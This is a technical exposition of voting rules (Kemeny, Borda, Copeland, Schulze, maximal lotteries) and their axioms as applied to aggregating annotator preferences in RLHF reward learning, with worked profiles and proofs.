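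The argument assumes that annotators are right more often than not. If a common misconception lowers each annotator's chance of being right to 0.4, a majority of 101 will be right only about 2 percent of the time. The argument also assumes that there is a correct answer. That is reasonable when annotators judge whether a proof is valid or a summary is accurate, and Conitzer and colleagues expect diverse feedback to improve accuracy on questions of fact. But if annotators disagree because they weigh honesty and discretion differently, there may be no correct ranking. Someone who believes in moral truths could still use the argument, but would have to show that each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong about them. For disagreements about values, then, the case for PMC rests mostly on equal treatment.

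### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose the candidates in the profile above are replies to the user who asked whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair. Response $a$ urges telling the friend, $b$ sets out the considerations on each side, and $c$ urges staying out of it. PMC requires $a$ to come first, although 49 of the 100 annotators rank it last and all 100 rank $b$ first or second. If the 49 had submitted $cba$ instead, the majority ranking would still be $abc$. It would match the other 51 annotators on every pair and the 49 on none, even though each annotator's vote counts equally in every pairwise comparison.

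If two of the 51 switch to the other group's ranking, the majority ranking becomes $bca$, and $a$ drops from first to last. Lederer and colleagues think this behaviour suits elections and searches for the truth but is wrong for many other uses. Their main example is a website that ranks hotels, where a user might ask for 60 percent weight on price, 30 percent on reviews and 10 percent on location. A majority method ranks the hotels by price alone.

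They recommend the *squared Kemeny* rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959 alongside the better-known rule that now bears his name. Both rules compare each possible output with the voters' rankings and count the pairs that they order differently. Kemeny's rule minimises the average of these distances, while the squared version minimises the average of their squares, which makes large distances especially costly. In the profile above, the squared costs of three possible outputs are:

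| Output | Distance from the 51 | Distance from the 49 | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 1.96 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 2.04 |

The rule returns $bac$, since the other three orders score above 1. This output agrees with each group on one of the two disputed pairs, and it stays the same as long as each group has more than a quarter of the voters. Lederer and colleagues prove that when a profile contains only two different rankings, the output divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the groups' sizes, up to rounding. If two groups with 70 and 30 percent of the weight disagree about ten pairs, the output agrees with the larger group on seven of them and with the smaller group on three.

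The guarantee is weaker with more than two rankings. The output can never be the exact reverse of a ranking with more than half the weight, but with six candidates it can be the reverse of one with about 17 percent. The rule satisfies PO because it never chooses an output if another is at least as close to every voter and closer to some. It violates PMC, as the example shows. Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings.

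*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead proposes a method that outputs a lottery over responses. Its main axiom requires the probability of each response to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. In the strongest form that fraction is 1, so a chatbot would urge telling the friend in 51 percent of conversations and set out both sides in the other 49 percent. Another axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size. Pairwise comparisons don't always show how many people rank each response first, so the method works out which shares are consistent with the data and builds the lottery from those. Adjusting a parameter moves the lottery towards the Condorcet winner but makes it less proportional.

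A lottery seems better suited to controversial questions than to factual ones. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, and they mention that a single reply could instead list several answers. But under strict proportionality, if 5 percent of annotators rank a false medical claim first, about one user in twenty will receive it.

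Defenders of PMC can also say that the example exaggerates the jump. Any rule that returns a single ranking must change abruptly somewhere, because there are only finitely many rankings. PMC also fixes only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. If annotators split 51 to 49 over two responses, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is $\ln(51/49)$, or about 0.04. In the idealised model of reinforcement learning, with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the winner becomes only 1.04 times as likely as the loser. With $\beta = 100$, it becomes about 55 times as likely. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on how strongly developers optimise for the reward.

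### Strength of preference and lost welfare

The majority ranking also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the profile about the affair, suppose the 51 value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.95, while the 49 value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0. The average value of $b$ is then 0.97 and that of $a$ is 0.51, so the majority ranking puts a much worse response first. But the same rankings also fit a population in which the 51 value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.1, while the 49 value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0.9. The averages are then 0.95 for $a$ and 0.54 for $b$. No method that uses only the rankings can distinguish these populations, so squared Kemeny, which puts $b$ first in both cases, does badly in the second.

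Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose up to half of the achievable average utility.

In the classic version of the problem, voters always choose what they like better, and every rule that elects Condorcet winners has infinite distortion. For example, suppose three voters have three different favourites and all rank $a$ second. Then $a$ beats each favourite by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, but if each voter values only their favourite, $a$ is worth nothing to anyone. Gölz and colleagues doubt that distortion in this setting is a sensible test. The Borda rule has infinite distortion too, and the best deterministic rule by this standard counts only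 first-place votes, a method that social choice theorists widely reject.

They therefore assume that people choose probabilistically, with each person following their own Bradley–Terry model. The reward gap between responses $x$ and $y$ is $\beta(u(x) - u(y))$, where $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ are the person's utilities, both between 0 and 1. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the reinforcement learning step. Strong preferences now produce more consistent answers than weak ones, so the comparisons carry some information about strength. But they don't carry enough. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many candidates, no method can guarantee a distortion below

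$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$.

The proof relies on a small minority with intense preferences. With $\beta = 5$, suppose about 2.5 percent of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority choose their favourite almost every time, and the majority choose against it only slightly more often than chance, so every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The minority's favourite has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but the comparisons do not distinguish it from the others.

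Gölz and colleagues prove that *maximal lotteries*, a majoritarian method, has the best possible worst-case distortion. The method chooses a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes, and Halpern and colleagues note that it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Borda rule tends to favour compromise candidates, and its worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high when $\beta$ is large. The result for maximal lotteries is a good reply to the claim that following majorities must be especially bad for welfare, but it concerns only which response to produce and doesn't show that the rest of a majority ranking is good.

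Developers who care about strength of preference may gain more from collecting better data than from changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, while one is not. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn each person's preferences.

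## Which standard voting methods satisfy the axioms

Ge and colleagues state that when any ranking is a possible output, every standard voting method satisfies PO but only some satisfy PMC. Two small profiles help to check this:

| Profile | Ballots | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters | three abc, two bca | abc |
| Nine voters | four abc, three cba, two bca | bca |

Among the five voters, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 3 votes to 2, and $b$ beats $c$ by 5 to 0. Among the nine voters, $b$ beats $a$ by 5 to 4 and $c$ by 6 to 3, and $c$ beats $a$ by 5 to 4.

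### Seven methods that return rankings

*Plurality* ranks candidates by how many voters put them first. In the nine-voter profile, $a$ has four first places, $c$ has three and $b$ has two, so plurality outputs $acb$, the reverse of the majority ranking. Jean-Charles de Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that a plurality winner can lose to every other candidate head to head, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts.

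Under the *Borda rule* with $m$ candidates, each voter gives $m-1$ points to their first choice, $m-2$ to their second, and so on down to 0. In the five-voter profile, $b$ scores 7, $a$ scores 6 and $c$ scores 2, so the output is $bac$.

*Instant-runoff* voting usually elects a single winner, but *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) also uses it to produce a ranking. The method deletes the candidate with the fewest first places, puts it in the lowest open place in the ranking, recounts the ballots without it, and repeats this until every candidate has a place. In the nine-voter profile it deletes $b$ first. The two voters who had $b$ on top prefer $c$ to $a$, so $c$ now leads $a$ by five to four and the output is $cab$.

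The other methods compare candidates in pairs. *Copeland's rule* ranks candidates by how many others they beat. *Kemeny's rule* returns the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. *Ranked pairs* works through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.

The *Schulze method* also counts indirect victories. A path from $a$ to $b$ is a chain of majorities, such as $a$ over $c$ and $c$ over $b$, and its strength is the size of the smallest majority in the chain. The method ranks $a$ above $b$ if the strongest path from $a$ to $b$ is stronger than the strongest path from $b$ to $a$. This relation never forms a cycle, but it can leave ties.

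Ranked pairs and Schulze differ from Copeland mainly in how they handle cycles. In the 23-voter profile of Conitzer and colleagues, four voters submit $abc$, four $acb$, nine $bca$, four $cab$ and two $cba$. Candidate $c$ beats $a$ by 15 to 8, $b$ beats $c$ by 13 to 10, and $a$ beats $b$ by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs keeps the two larger majorities, drops the smallest, and returns $bca$. Schulze returns the same ranking. For example, it puts $b$ above $a$ because the path from $b$ through $c$ to $a$ has strength 13, while the strongest path from $a$ to $b$ has strength 12. Under Copeland's rule, all three candidates tie because each wins one contest.

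The table below gives each method's output for the two small profiles, and whether the method satisfies the axioms in general.

| Method | Five voters | Nine voters | PO | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | abc | acb | depends on tie-breaking | no |
| Instant-runoff | abc | cab | depends on tie-breaking | no |
| Borda | bac | b first, a and c tied | yes | no |
| Copeland | abc | bca | yes | yes |
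| Kemeny | abc | bca | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | abc | bca | yes | yes |
| Schulze | abc | bca | yes | yes |

The two profiles prove every "no" in the table, because an output that differs from the majority ranking violates PMC. The other entries need an argument that covers all profiles.

### Copeland's rule satisfies both axioms

If a majority ranking exists, its candidates have Copeland scores of $m-1, m-2, \ldots, 0$ from top to bottom. Sorting by score therefore returns the majority ranking, so Copeland's rule satisfies PMC.

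For PO, suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, and let $x$ be any candidate that $b$ beats. More than half the voters rank $b$ above $x$. Those voters also rank $a$ above $b$, and therefore $a$ above $x$, so $a$ beats $x$ too. Candidate $a$ thus beats everyone that $b$ beats, and it also beats $b$ itself, which gives

$$\text{score}(a) \geq \text{score}(b) + 1.$$

The two candidates can never tie, so PO holds however the rule breaks ties.

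This proof works only if each voter supplies a complete ranking. Suppose instead that different annotators compare different pairs. Everyone who compares $a$ with $b$ prefers $a$. A second group prefers $b$ to both $x$ and $y$, and a third prefers $x$ and $y$ to $a$. Then $b$ beats two candidates and $a$ beats only one, so Copeland's rule ranks $b$ higher.

### The other methods that satisfy PO

For the Borda rule, PO is immediate. If every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, every ballot gives $a$ more points.

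Kemeny's rule satisfies both axioms. It is Pareto optimal because swapping two alternatives that a ranking places in the opposite order from every voter brings that ranking closer to every ballot. It is pairwise majority consistent because a majority ranking agrees with more pairwise votes than any other ranking.

Ranked pairs processes majorities from largest to smallest, so it starts with any unanimous preferences. These never form a cycle, so the method keeps them all. If a majority ranking exists, the majorities contain no cycle, so the method keeps all of them and returns that ranking.

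The Schulze method satisfies both axioms. If all $n$ voters rank $a$ above $b$, the direct path from $a$ to $b$ has strength $n$. Any path from $b$ back to $a$ is weaker, because a path of strength $n$ would consist entirely of unanimous preferences, and every voter would then rank $b$ above $a$. So $a$ finishes above $b$. If the profile has a majority ranking, every chain of majorities leads down that ranking, so no path leads from a lower candidate to a higher one, and the method returns the majority ranking. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, lists the Pareto property among many others that the method satisfies.

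### Plurality, instant-runoff and ties

Suppose again that every voter ranks $a$ above $b$. Then $b$ has no first places while $a$ remains in the count, so plurality cannot score $b$ above $a$, and instant-runoff can eliminate $a$ before $b$ only if $a$ has no first places either. In that case the two candidates tie, and the tie-break may put $b$ above $a$. For example, if every voter submits $acb$, then $b$ and $c$ tie at zero under both methods. Breaking the tie alphabetically produces $abc$, although everyone prefers $c$ to $b$.

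Such ties are common when there are many candidates and few voters. If three annotators rank nine responses, at least six responses get no first-place votes. Boehmer and colleagues simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, drawing ballots at random around a common ranking. When the average ballot disagreed with that ranking on at most about 15 percent of pairs, instant-runoff had to break ties in more than half of its rounds. Unanimous preferences are also most common when ballots are similar, so this weakness appears where PO applies to the most pairs.

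Either method satisfies PO if it breaks ties by Borda score, because a candidate that everyone prefers to another always has the higher score. Another remedy is to build the ranking from the top down. Boehmer and colleagues study a version of plurality that repeatedly gives the next position to the candidate with the most first-place votes, removes that candidate and recounts. It never chooses $b$ while $a$ remains, because $b$ has no first-place votes and the chosen candidate must have at least one. It still violates PMC, because it ranks $a$ first in the nine-voter profile.

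The claim that every standard method satisfies PO is therefore correct without qualification for five of the seven methods. For plurality and instant-runoff, it is correct if PO only forbids reversing a unanimous preference, or if the methods break ties suitably. A clearer exception is the committee's series of head-to-head votes, which involved no ties and ranked $d$ first and $a$ last, although all three voters preferred $a$ to $d$. This is arguably a standard voting method, since legislatures vote on amendments in much the same way.

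### Why scoring rules cannot follow the majority

Plurality and Borda are both *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. One might hope that some other set of points would satisfy PMC. Condorcet showed in 1785 that none does, with a profile of 81 voters that the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | abc |
| 1 | acb |
| 29 | bac |
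| 10 | bca |
| 10 | cab |
| 1 | cba |

The majority ranking is $abc$, with $a$ ahead of $b$ by 41 votes to 40. But $a$ has 31 first places and 39 second places, while $b$ has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places. If first place earns $s_1$ points and second place $s_2$, then

$$\text{score}(b) - \text{score}(a) = 8(s_1 - s_2).$$

To put $a$ ahead, a rule would have to give more points for second place than for first. If the two places earn equal points, $a$ and $b$ tie, and the rule produces the majority ranking only if the tie is broken in favor of $a$. More candidates can outscore the Condorcet winner as the field grows. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that with $m$ candidates, there are profiles in which at least $m-2$ of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place, which means at least seven when there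 are nine responses.

Scoring rules fail pairwise majority consistency because they use only how often each candidate occupies each place. These counts do not show which of $a$ and $b$ is ranked higher on each ballot, so they cannot always determine whether a majority prefers $a$ to $b$.

The Borda rule comes closer than other scoring rules, because its scores can also be computed by adding up pairwise votes. But in this sum, a large win can make up for a narrow loss. In the five-voter profile, $b$ gets two votes against $a$ and five against $c$, while $a$ gets three against each of the others. Borda therefore ranks $b$, with seven votes in total, above $a$, with six, even though a majority prefers $a$ to $b$. This matters for reward learning because, as Ge and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted rewards produces the Borda ranking.

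Donald Saari uses Condorcet's profile to argue that Borda is right and the majority is wrong. He sets aside 30 voters, ten each with the ballots $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, and three more with $acb$, $cba$ and $bac$. In each group, every candidate is first, second and last equally often, so Saari treats the votes as cancelling out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 submit $bac$ and 20 submit $abc$, which makes $b$ the natural winner. Majority rule elects $a$ instead, because the group of 30 prefers $a$ to $b$ by 20 votes to 10, and this margin just outweighs $b$'s lead among the other voters. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, uses a method from electric circuit analysis to separate the cyclic part of the net preferences in any election from the rest. The cyclic part has no effect on Borda scores, because each candidate's net gains and losses in that part are equal.

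Saari's argument is plausible if we see the 30 voters as expressing a perfectly balanced view of three candidates, but less so if the question is whether $a$ is better than $b$, since two-thirds of them rank $a$ above $b$.

Recomputing Borda scores after each elimination recovers part of Condorcet's criterion. *Baldwin's rule* repeatedly deletes the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recomputes the scores. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its pairwise contests, so its score is always above average and the rule never deletes it. In *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Goto and Nakada (2026) work out exactly which elimination procedures based on Borda scores never delete a Condorcet winner.

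Baldwin's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it still violates PMC because it can get the lower places wrong. If three voters submit $abc$ and two submit $cab$, the Borda scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 8, 3 and 4. The rule deletes $b$ first and returns $acb$. The majority ranking is $abc$, which three of the five voters submitted.

### How the axioms coexist despite Arrow's theorem

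*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is Arrow's requirement that the order of $a$ and $b$ depend only on how the voters order those two. By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship can satisfy IIA and respect unanimity on every profile of three or more candidates.

Copeland's rule, with a fixed order for breaking ties, produces a complete ranking for every profile. It satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it violates IIA. The same is true of Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze.

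PMC conflicts with IIA even without PO. Take three voters with the ballots $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. Majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$, so any output must reverse at least one of these preferences. Suppose it puts $b$ above $a$. If every voter then moves $c$ to the bottom, the ballots become $abc$, $bac$ and $abc$. The majority ranking is now $abc$, so PMC requires $a$ above $b$. This violates IIA, because the output's order of $a$ and $b$ has changed although no voter changed their order of the two. If the output reverses one of the other majority preferences instead, the same argument works after relabeling the alternatives.

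If a method violates IIA, the order of two responses can depend on which other responses the annotators saw. A method that satisfies PMC limits this problem because it orders each pair by majority whenever the profile has a majority ranking. Other responses can affect the order of a pair only when the profile has a cycle or a tie.

Borda gives no such protection. In the five-voter profile, it ranks $b$ above $a$ by 7 points to 6. If the two voters who submitted $bca$ change their ballots to $bac$, it ranks $a$ above $b$ by 8 points to 7. The majority ranking is $abc$ both before and after, and no voter has changed their order of $a$ and $b$. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a weaker condition that Borda does meet, which protects the comparison of $a$ and $b$ only if each voter also keeps the same number of candidates between $a$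 and $b$.

### What Kemeny gains when electorates merge

If a method returns the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it should also return that ranking for their pooled data. This property is called *consistency*, though some papers call it reinforcement or separability. Because a method may have several tied outputs, the full condition is that if the two groups have any output rankings in common, the outputs for the merged group are exactly those common rankings.

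Kemeny's rule satisfies this condition because the number of votes that a ranking contradicts in the merged group is the sum of the numbers in the two separate groups. A ranking that minimises both numbers therefore minimises their sum, and when such a ranking exists, any ranking that fails to minimise one of them has a larger sum.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies consistency, Pareto optimality, equal treatment of candidates and a version of Condorcet's principle for rankings. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) uses this theorem to show that several other rules that adopt the majority's judgments whenever those are coherent violate consistency.

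A pair of groups that the Stanford Encyclopedia uses for a related proof shows how Copeland's rule fails:

| Group | Ballots | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | two abc, two bca, two cab | any ranking | abc, bca or cab |
| Second | one abc, two bac | bac | bac |
| Merged | three abc, two bca, two cab, two bac | abc | abc |

In the first group each candidate beats one other, so all three tie under Copeland's rule and every ranking is a possible output, including $bac$. The second group also produces $bac$. Consistency then requires $bac$ for the merged group, but Copeland's rule returns the majority ranking there, which is $abc$. Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict because it does not output $bac$ for the first group, where $bac$ contradicts ten pairwise votes and each of the three rankings that Kemeny allows contradicts eight.

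The guarantee applies to entire rankings but not to individual places in them. In the example, Kemeny can rank $b$ first for the first group and must rank $b$ first for the second, yet it ranks $a$ first when the groups merge. No method that always elects the Condorcet winner can avoid such reversals. The first group treats all three candidates alike, so whichever one the method chooses for that group, a second group with suitably renamed candidates produces the same reversal. Borda is consistent in a stronger sense, since a candidate that outscores another in both groups also outscores it in the merged group.

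Kemeny's rule also satisfies a weak form of IIA. Boehmer and colleagues cite Young's result that removing the first or last candidate from a Kemeny ranking leaves the order of the others unchanged. If the remaining candidates had a better order, using it in the original ranking would have improved that ranking too. A developer could therefore discard the lowest-ranked response without changing the order of the rest.

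The main drawback of Kemeny's rule is that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases with many candidates. Even checking that a proposed ranking is optimal is hard. A computer can try all 362,880 rankings of nine responses, but there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings of 20. Copeland's rule needs only the winner of each pairwise contest, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes an algorithm for Schulze whose running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates.

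The choice of method also depends on how it handles near-copies of a response. Suppose three annotators submit the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, so that every candidate has a Copeland score of 1. A developer then adds two paraphrases of $b$. Each annotator ranks the three versions of $b$ next to one another, but they disagree about which is best, and each version beats one of the others. Now $a$ beats three candidates, each version of $b$ beats two, and $c$ still beats one. Copeland's rule puts $a$ first only because the developer added copies of a response that $a$ beats. Kemeny's rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Schulze's paper shows that his method is not, and *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows the same for ranked pairs, but neither method has Kemeny's consistency.

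## Reward learning when each response gets its own score

The Bradley–Terry fit is easiest to analyse when the rewards are unrestricted. Suppose every voter compares every pair of the $m$ responses to one prompt, and the developer can give each response any number as its reward. Minimising the loss then ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Real reward models lack this freedom, but the idealised case shows how the loss itself handles disagreement, apart from any effect of restricting the reward function.

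### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that the model's probability of preferring $a$ to $x$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(x))$. With the same number of comparisons for every pair, the total loss is proportional to

$$L(r) = \sum_{a \neq b} w_{a \succ b} \ln\left(1 + e^{r(b) - r(a)}\right).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For response $a$ the derivative is

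$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{x \neq a} \left[\sigma(r(a) - r(x)) - w_{a \succ x}\right],$$

so the best rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{x \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(x)) = \sum_{x \neq a} w_{a \succ x}.$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s Borda score divided by the number of voters, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that quantity. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total, though its predictions for individual pairs may all be wrong.

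We add $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides, which counts $a$ as tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes $h(r(a))$, where $h(t) = \sum_x \sigma(t - r(x))$ and the sum runs over all responses. The function $h$ is strictly increasing and is the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward, and responses with equal scores have equal rewards.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals back to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, but all of them assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to voters who simply disagree. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and co-authors with a similar statement, and Siththaranjan and co-authors with restating it for RLHF.

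Some profiles have no finite optimal rewards. If every annotator prefers each response in one group to each response outside it, widening the reward gap between that group and the rest always lowers the loss. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a general condition for a finite optimum to exist, and when annotators compare every pair, only such a group can rule one out. Even without a finite optimum, rewards close enough to optimal follow the Borda order. A developer can also keep the rewards finite by adding a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$, to the loss. This adds $\lambda r(a)$ to the left-hand side of the equation, which still increases with $r(a)$, so the ranking does not change.

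### Unanimity holds and the majority can lose

Pareto optimality holds because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. PMC does not hold because the Borda rule violates it. If three voters submit $abc$ and two submit $bca$, the majority ranking is $abc$. But with $r(a)$ fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives $b$ a reward of about 0.31 and $c$ about −1.24, so $b$ ranks first.

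| Preference | Share of voters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The two fitted probabilities for $a$ add up to 1.2, as the voters' shares do, but neither is close to the share it should match. The unanimous preference for $b$ over $c$ pushes those two rewards far apart. Since $a$ beats each of them only narrowly, its reward cannot be close to both, and the best fit puts it between them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the candidates, and calls the result counterintuitive. A supporter of the Borda rule would reply that $b$ is the only response that nobody ranks last.

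Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda rule tends to favour compromises, so it can rank bland responses above distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Other models of noisy choice

The link to the Borda rule depends on the logistic formula. Noothigattu and colleagues study a wider class, *random utility models*, in which a person perceives the value of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better. The probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is $F(r(a) - r(b))$ for some increasing function $F$. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Noothigattu and colleagues fit the rewards to pooled comparisons by maximum likelihood, and allow some pairs to be compared more often than others.

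| Axiom | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If a has the better record against b and against every other response, a's reward is at least b's | Holds |
| Monotonicity | An extra win for a over b never lowers a, or raises b, relative to any response | Holds |
| PMC | If the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it | Fails |
| Separability | If two datasets both put a above b, so does the merged dataset | Fails |

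The first result assumes only that $F$ is strictly increasing. The others also assume that $F$ is differentiable and that $\log F$ is concave, or strictly concave for the two failure results. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller both satisfy all of these assumptions.

The proof of Pareto efficiency works by swapping two rewards. If $a$ has a better record than $b$ but a lower reward, exchanging their rewards makes the data more probable, so the original rewards were not optimal. Monotonicity is harder to prove, and Noothigattu and colleagues regard it as their main result. With three responses and $r(a)$ fixed at 0, an extra win for $a$ over $b$ lowers the optimal reward for $b$. The optimal reward for $c$ moves in the same direction as $b$'s, so $a$'s reward rises relative to both. Monotonicity gives annotators a reason to take part, since each answer can only move the rewards the way they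 intended.

Reward learning can violate PMC even when each response gets its own score. Suppose $a$ ties with both $b$ and $c$, while $b$ beats $c$ by 100 to 1. By symmetry, the best reward for $a$ is exactly halfway between the other two, which puts $b$ above $a$. Giving $a$ a tiny majority over each of them moves the rewards only slightly, so $b$ still has the highest reward even though the majority ranking is now $abc$.

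This negative result also holds when every pair has the same number of comparisons, because the symmetry argument and the five-voter profile both still work. Ge and colleagues write that the result depends strongly on having different numbers of comparisons for different pairs, which is true of the published example and proof, where $b$ and $c$ are compared many more times than the other pairs. Failures are not rare. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares at random between 50 and 100 percent, Bradley–Terry violated PMC in 16.6 percent of cases. With equal numbers of comparisons, the rate calculated from Borda scores is exactly one in six.

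Unequal numbers of comparisons matter more for separability. In one of the paper's datasets, $a$ beats $c$ by 6 to 4 and $c$ beats $b$ by 100 to 1. In another, $a$ again beats $c$ by 6 to 4, but $b$ beats $a$ by 100 to 1. The order fitted to each dataset alone puts $a$ above $c$. When the datasets are merged, the lopsided results for $c$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$ outweigh the 12 to 8 lead of $a$ over $c$, and the fitted order is $cba$. That seems a sensible reading of the data. With Bradley–Terry, merging can reverse a shared ranking like this only when the numbers of comparisons differ, because otherwise the Borda scores of the two datasets add up.

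### Which pairs the annotators compare

When some pairs are compared far more often than others, the Bradley–Terry fit can even rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. Suppose half the population ranks four responses $abcd$ and the other half ranks them $cdab$. Everyone prefers $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$, and the population splits evenly on every other pair. Annotators compare $a$ with $d$, $b$ with $c$, and $c$ with $d$ 100 times each, but they compare $a$ with $b$ only once. The fit places $a$ close to $d$ and $b$ close to $c$, because those pairs tie, and places $c$ far above $d$. So $b$'s reward is about 4.5 higher than $a$'s, although everyone prefers $a$. This doesn't contradict the theorem on Pareto efficiency, because the unequal sample does not meet the theorem's condition.

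The Borda result still holds under one common kind of unequal sampling. If the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from a language model, the fit ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that model. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score in this more general way. The order then depends on how often the model produces each response. If 60 percent of people rank three responses $abc$ and 40 percent rank them $bca$, then $b$ gets the highest reward only if $c$ makes up more than a fifth of the draws. If $c$ makes up less than a fifth, the fit puts $a$ first, as the majority does.

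Near-duplicates have a similar effect. When those three responses are sampled equally, $b$ leads $a$ by 1.4 to 1.2. Suppose we add three paraphrases of $b$, and people are evenly split between $b$ and each paraphrase. Each one adds 0.5 to the score of $b$ but 0.6 to the score of $a$, because $a$ beats it 60 to 40. Now $a$ leads by 3.0 to 2.9, even though nobody has changed their mind about $a$, $b$ or $c$.

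According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard Bradley–Terry learning is not robust to such near-copies. Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons involving responses that closely resemble many others. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and the guarantee depends on how good that measure is.

### Training on majority labels

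Suppose the developer takes a majority vote on each pair and trains only on the majority's preference. In the loss, each share $w_{a \succ b}$ becomes 1 if a majority prefers $a$ and 0 if a majority prefers $b$. The proof of the Borda result still holds, but the total on the right-hand side is now the number of majority contests that $a$ wins. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues call the method Copeland RLHF and conclude that, for complete rankings without ties, it satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

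The proof sets the derivatives to zero, which assumes that the loss has a finite optimum. It has none when there is a Condorcet winner, because raising the winner's reward always lowers the loss. The small penalty on large rewards ensures that a finite optimum exists. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the majority labels of the five-voter profile, the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76, which matches the majority's ranking.

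According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects already reduce annotations to majority labels and treat the rest of the information as noise. A majority of 51 percent then counts as much as a unanimous one. On a single pair that splits 51 to 49, ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives a reward gap of 0.04, while majority labels with the same penalty give a gap of about 2.1. If the two responses start equally likely, the larger gap makes the winner about eight times as likely as the loser after the idealised reinforcement learning step with $\beta = 1$. So one defence of PMC, that a narrow majority need not change the model's behaviour much, does not apply to rewards trained on majority labels.

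### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also suggest why RLHF works well in practice despite failing these axioms. They assume exactly one person labels each pair of responses. Different people may label different pairs, and even one person's labels may form a cycle. Every observed share is then 0 or 1, so standard training is the same as training on majority labels. They conclude that under this assumption RLHF satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency, but not PO or majority consistency. The counterexample to PO is a cycle of three single labels, which gives all three responses equal rewards.

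The result is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is a single person. Suppose a different annotator, drawn at random from the 60–40 population above, labels each of the three pairs. The labels match the population's majority ranking $abc$ only 36 percent of the time. They put $b$ first 40 percent of the time and form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent. Training follows the labels in every case, so it usually does not return the ranking that most people support.

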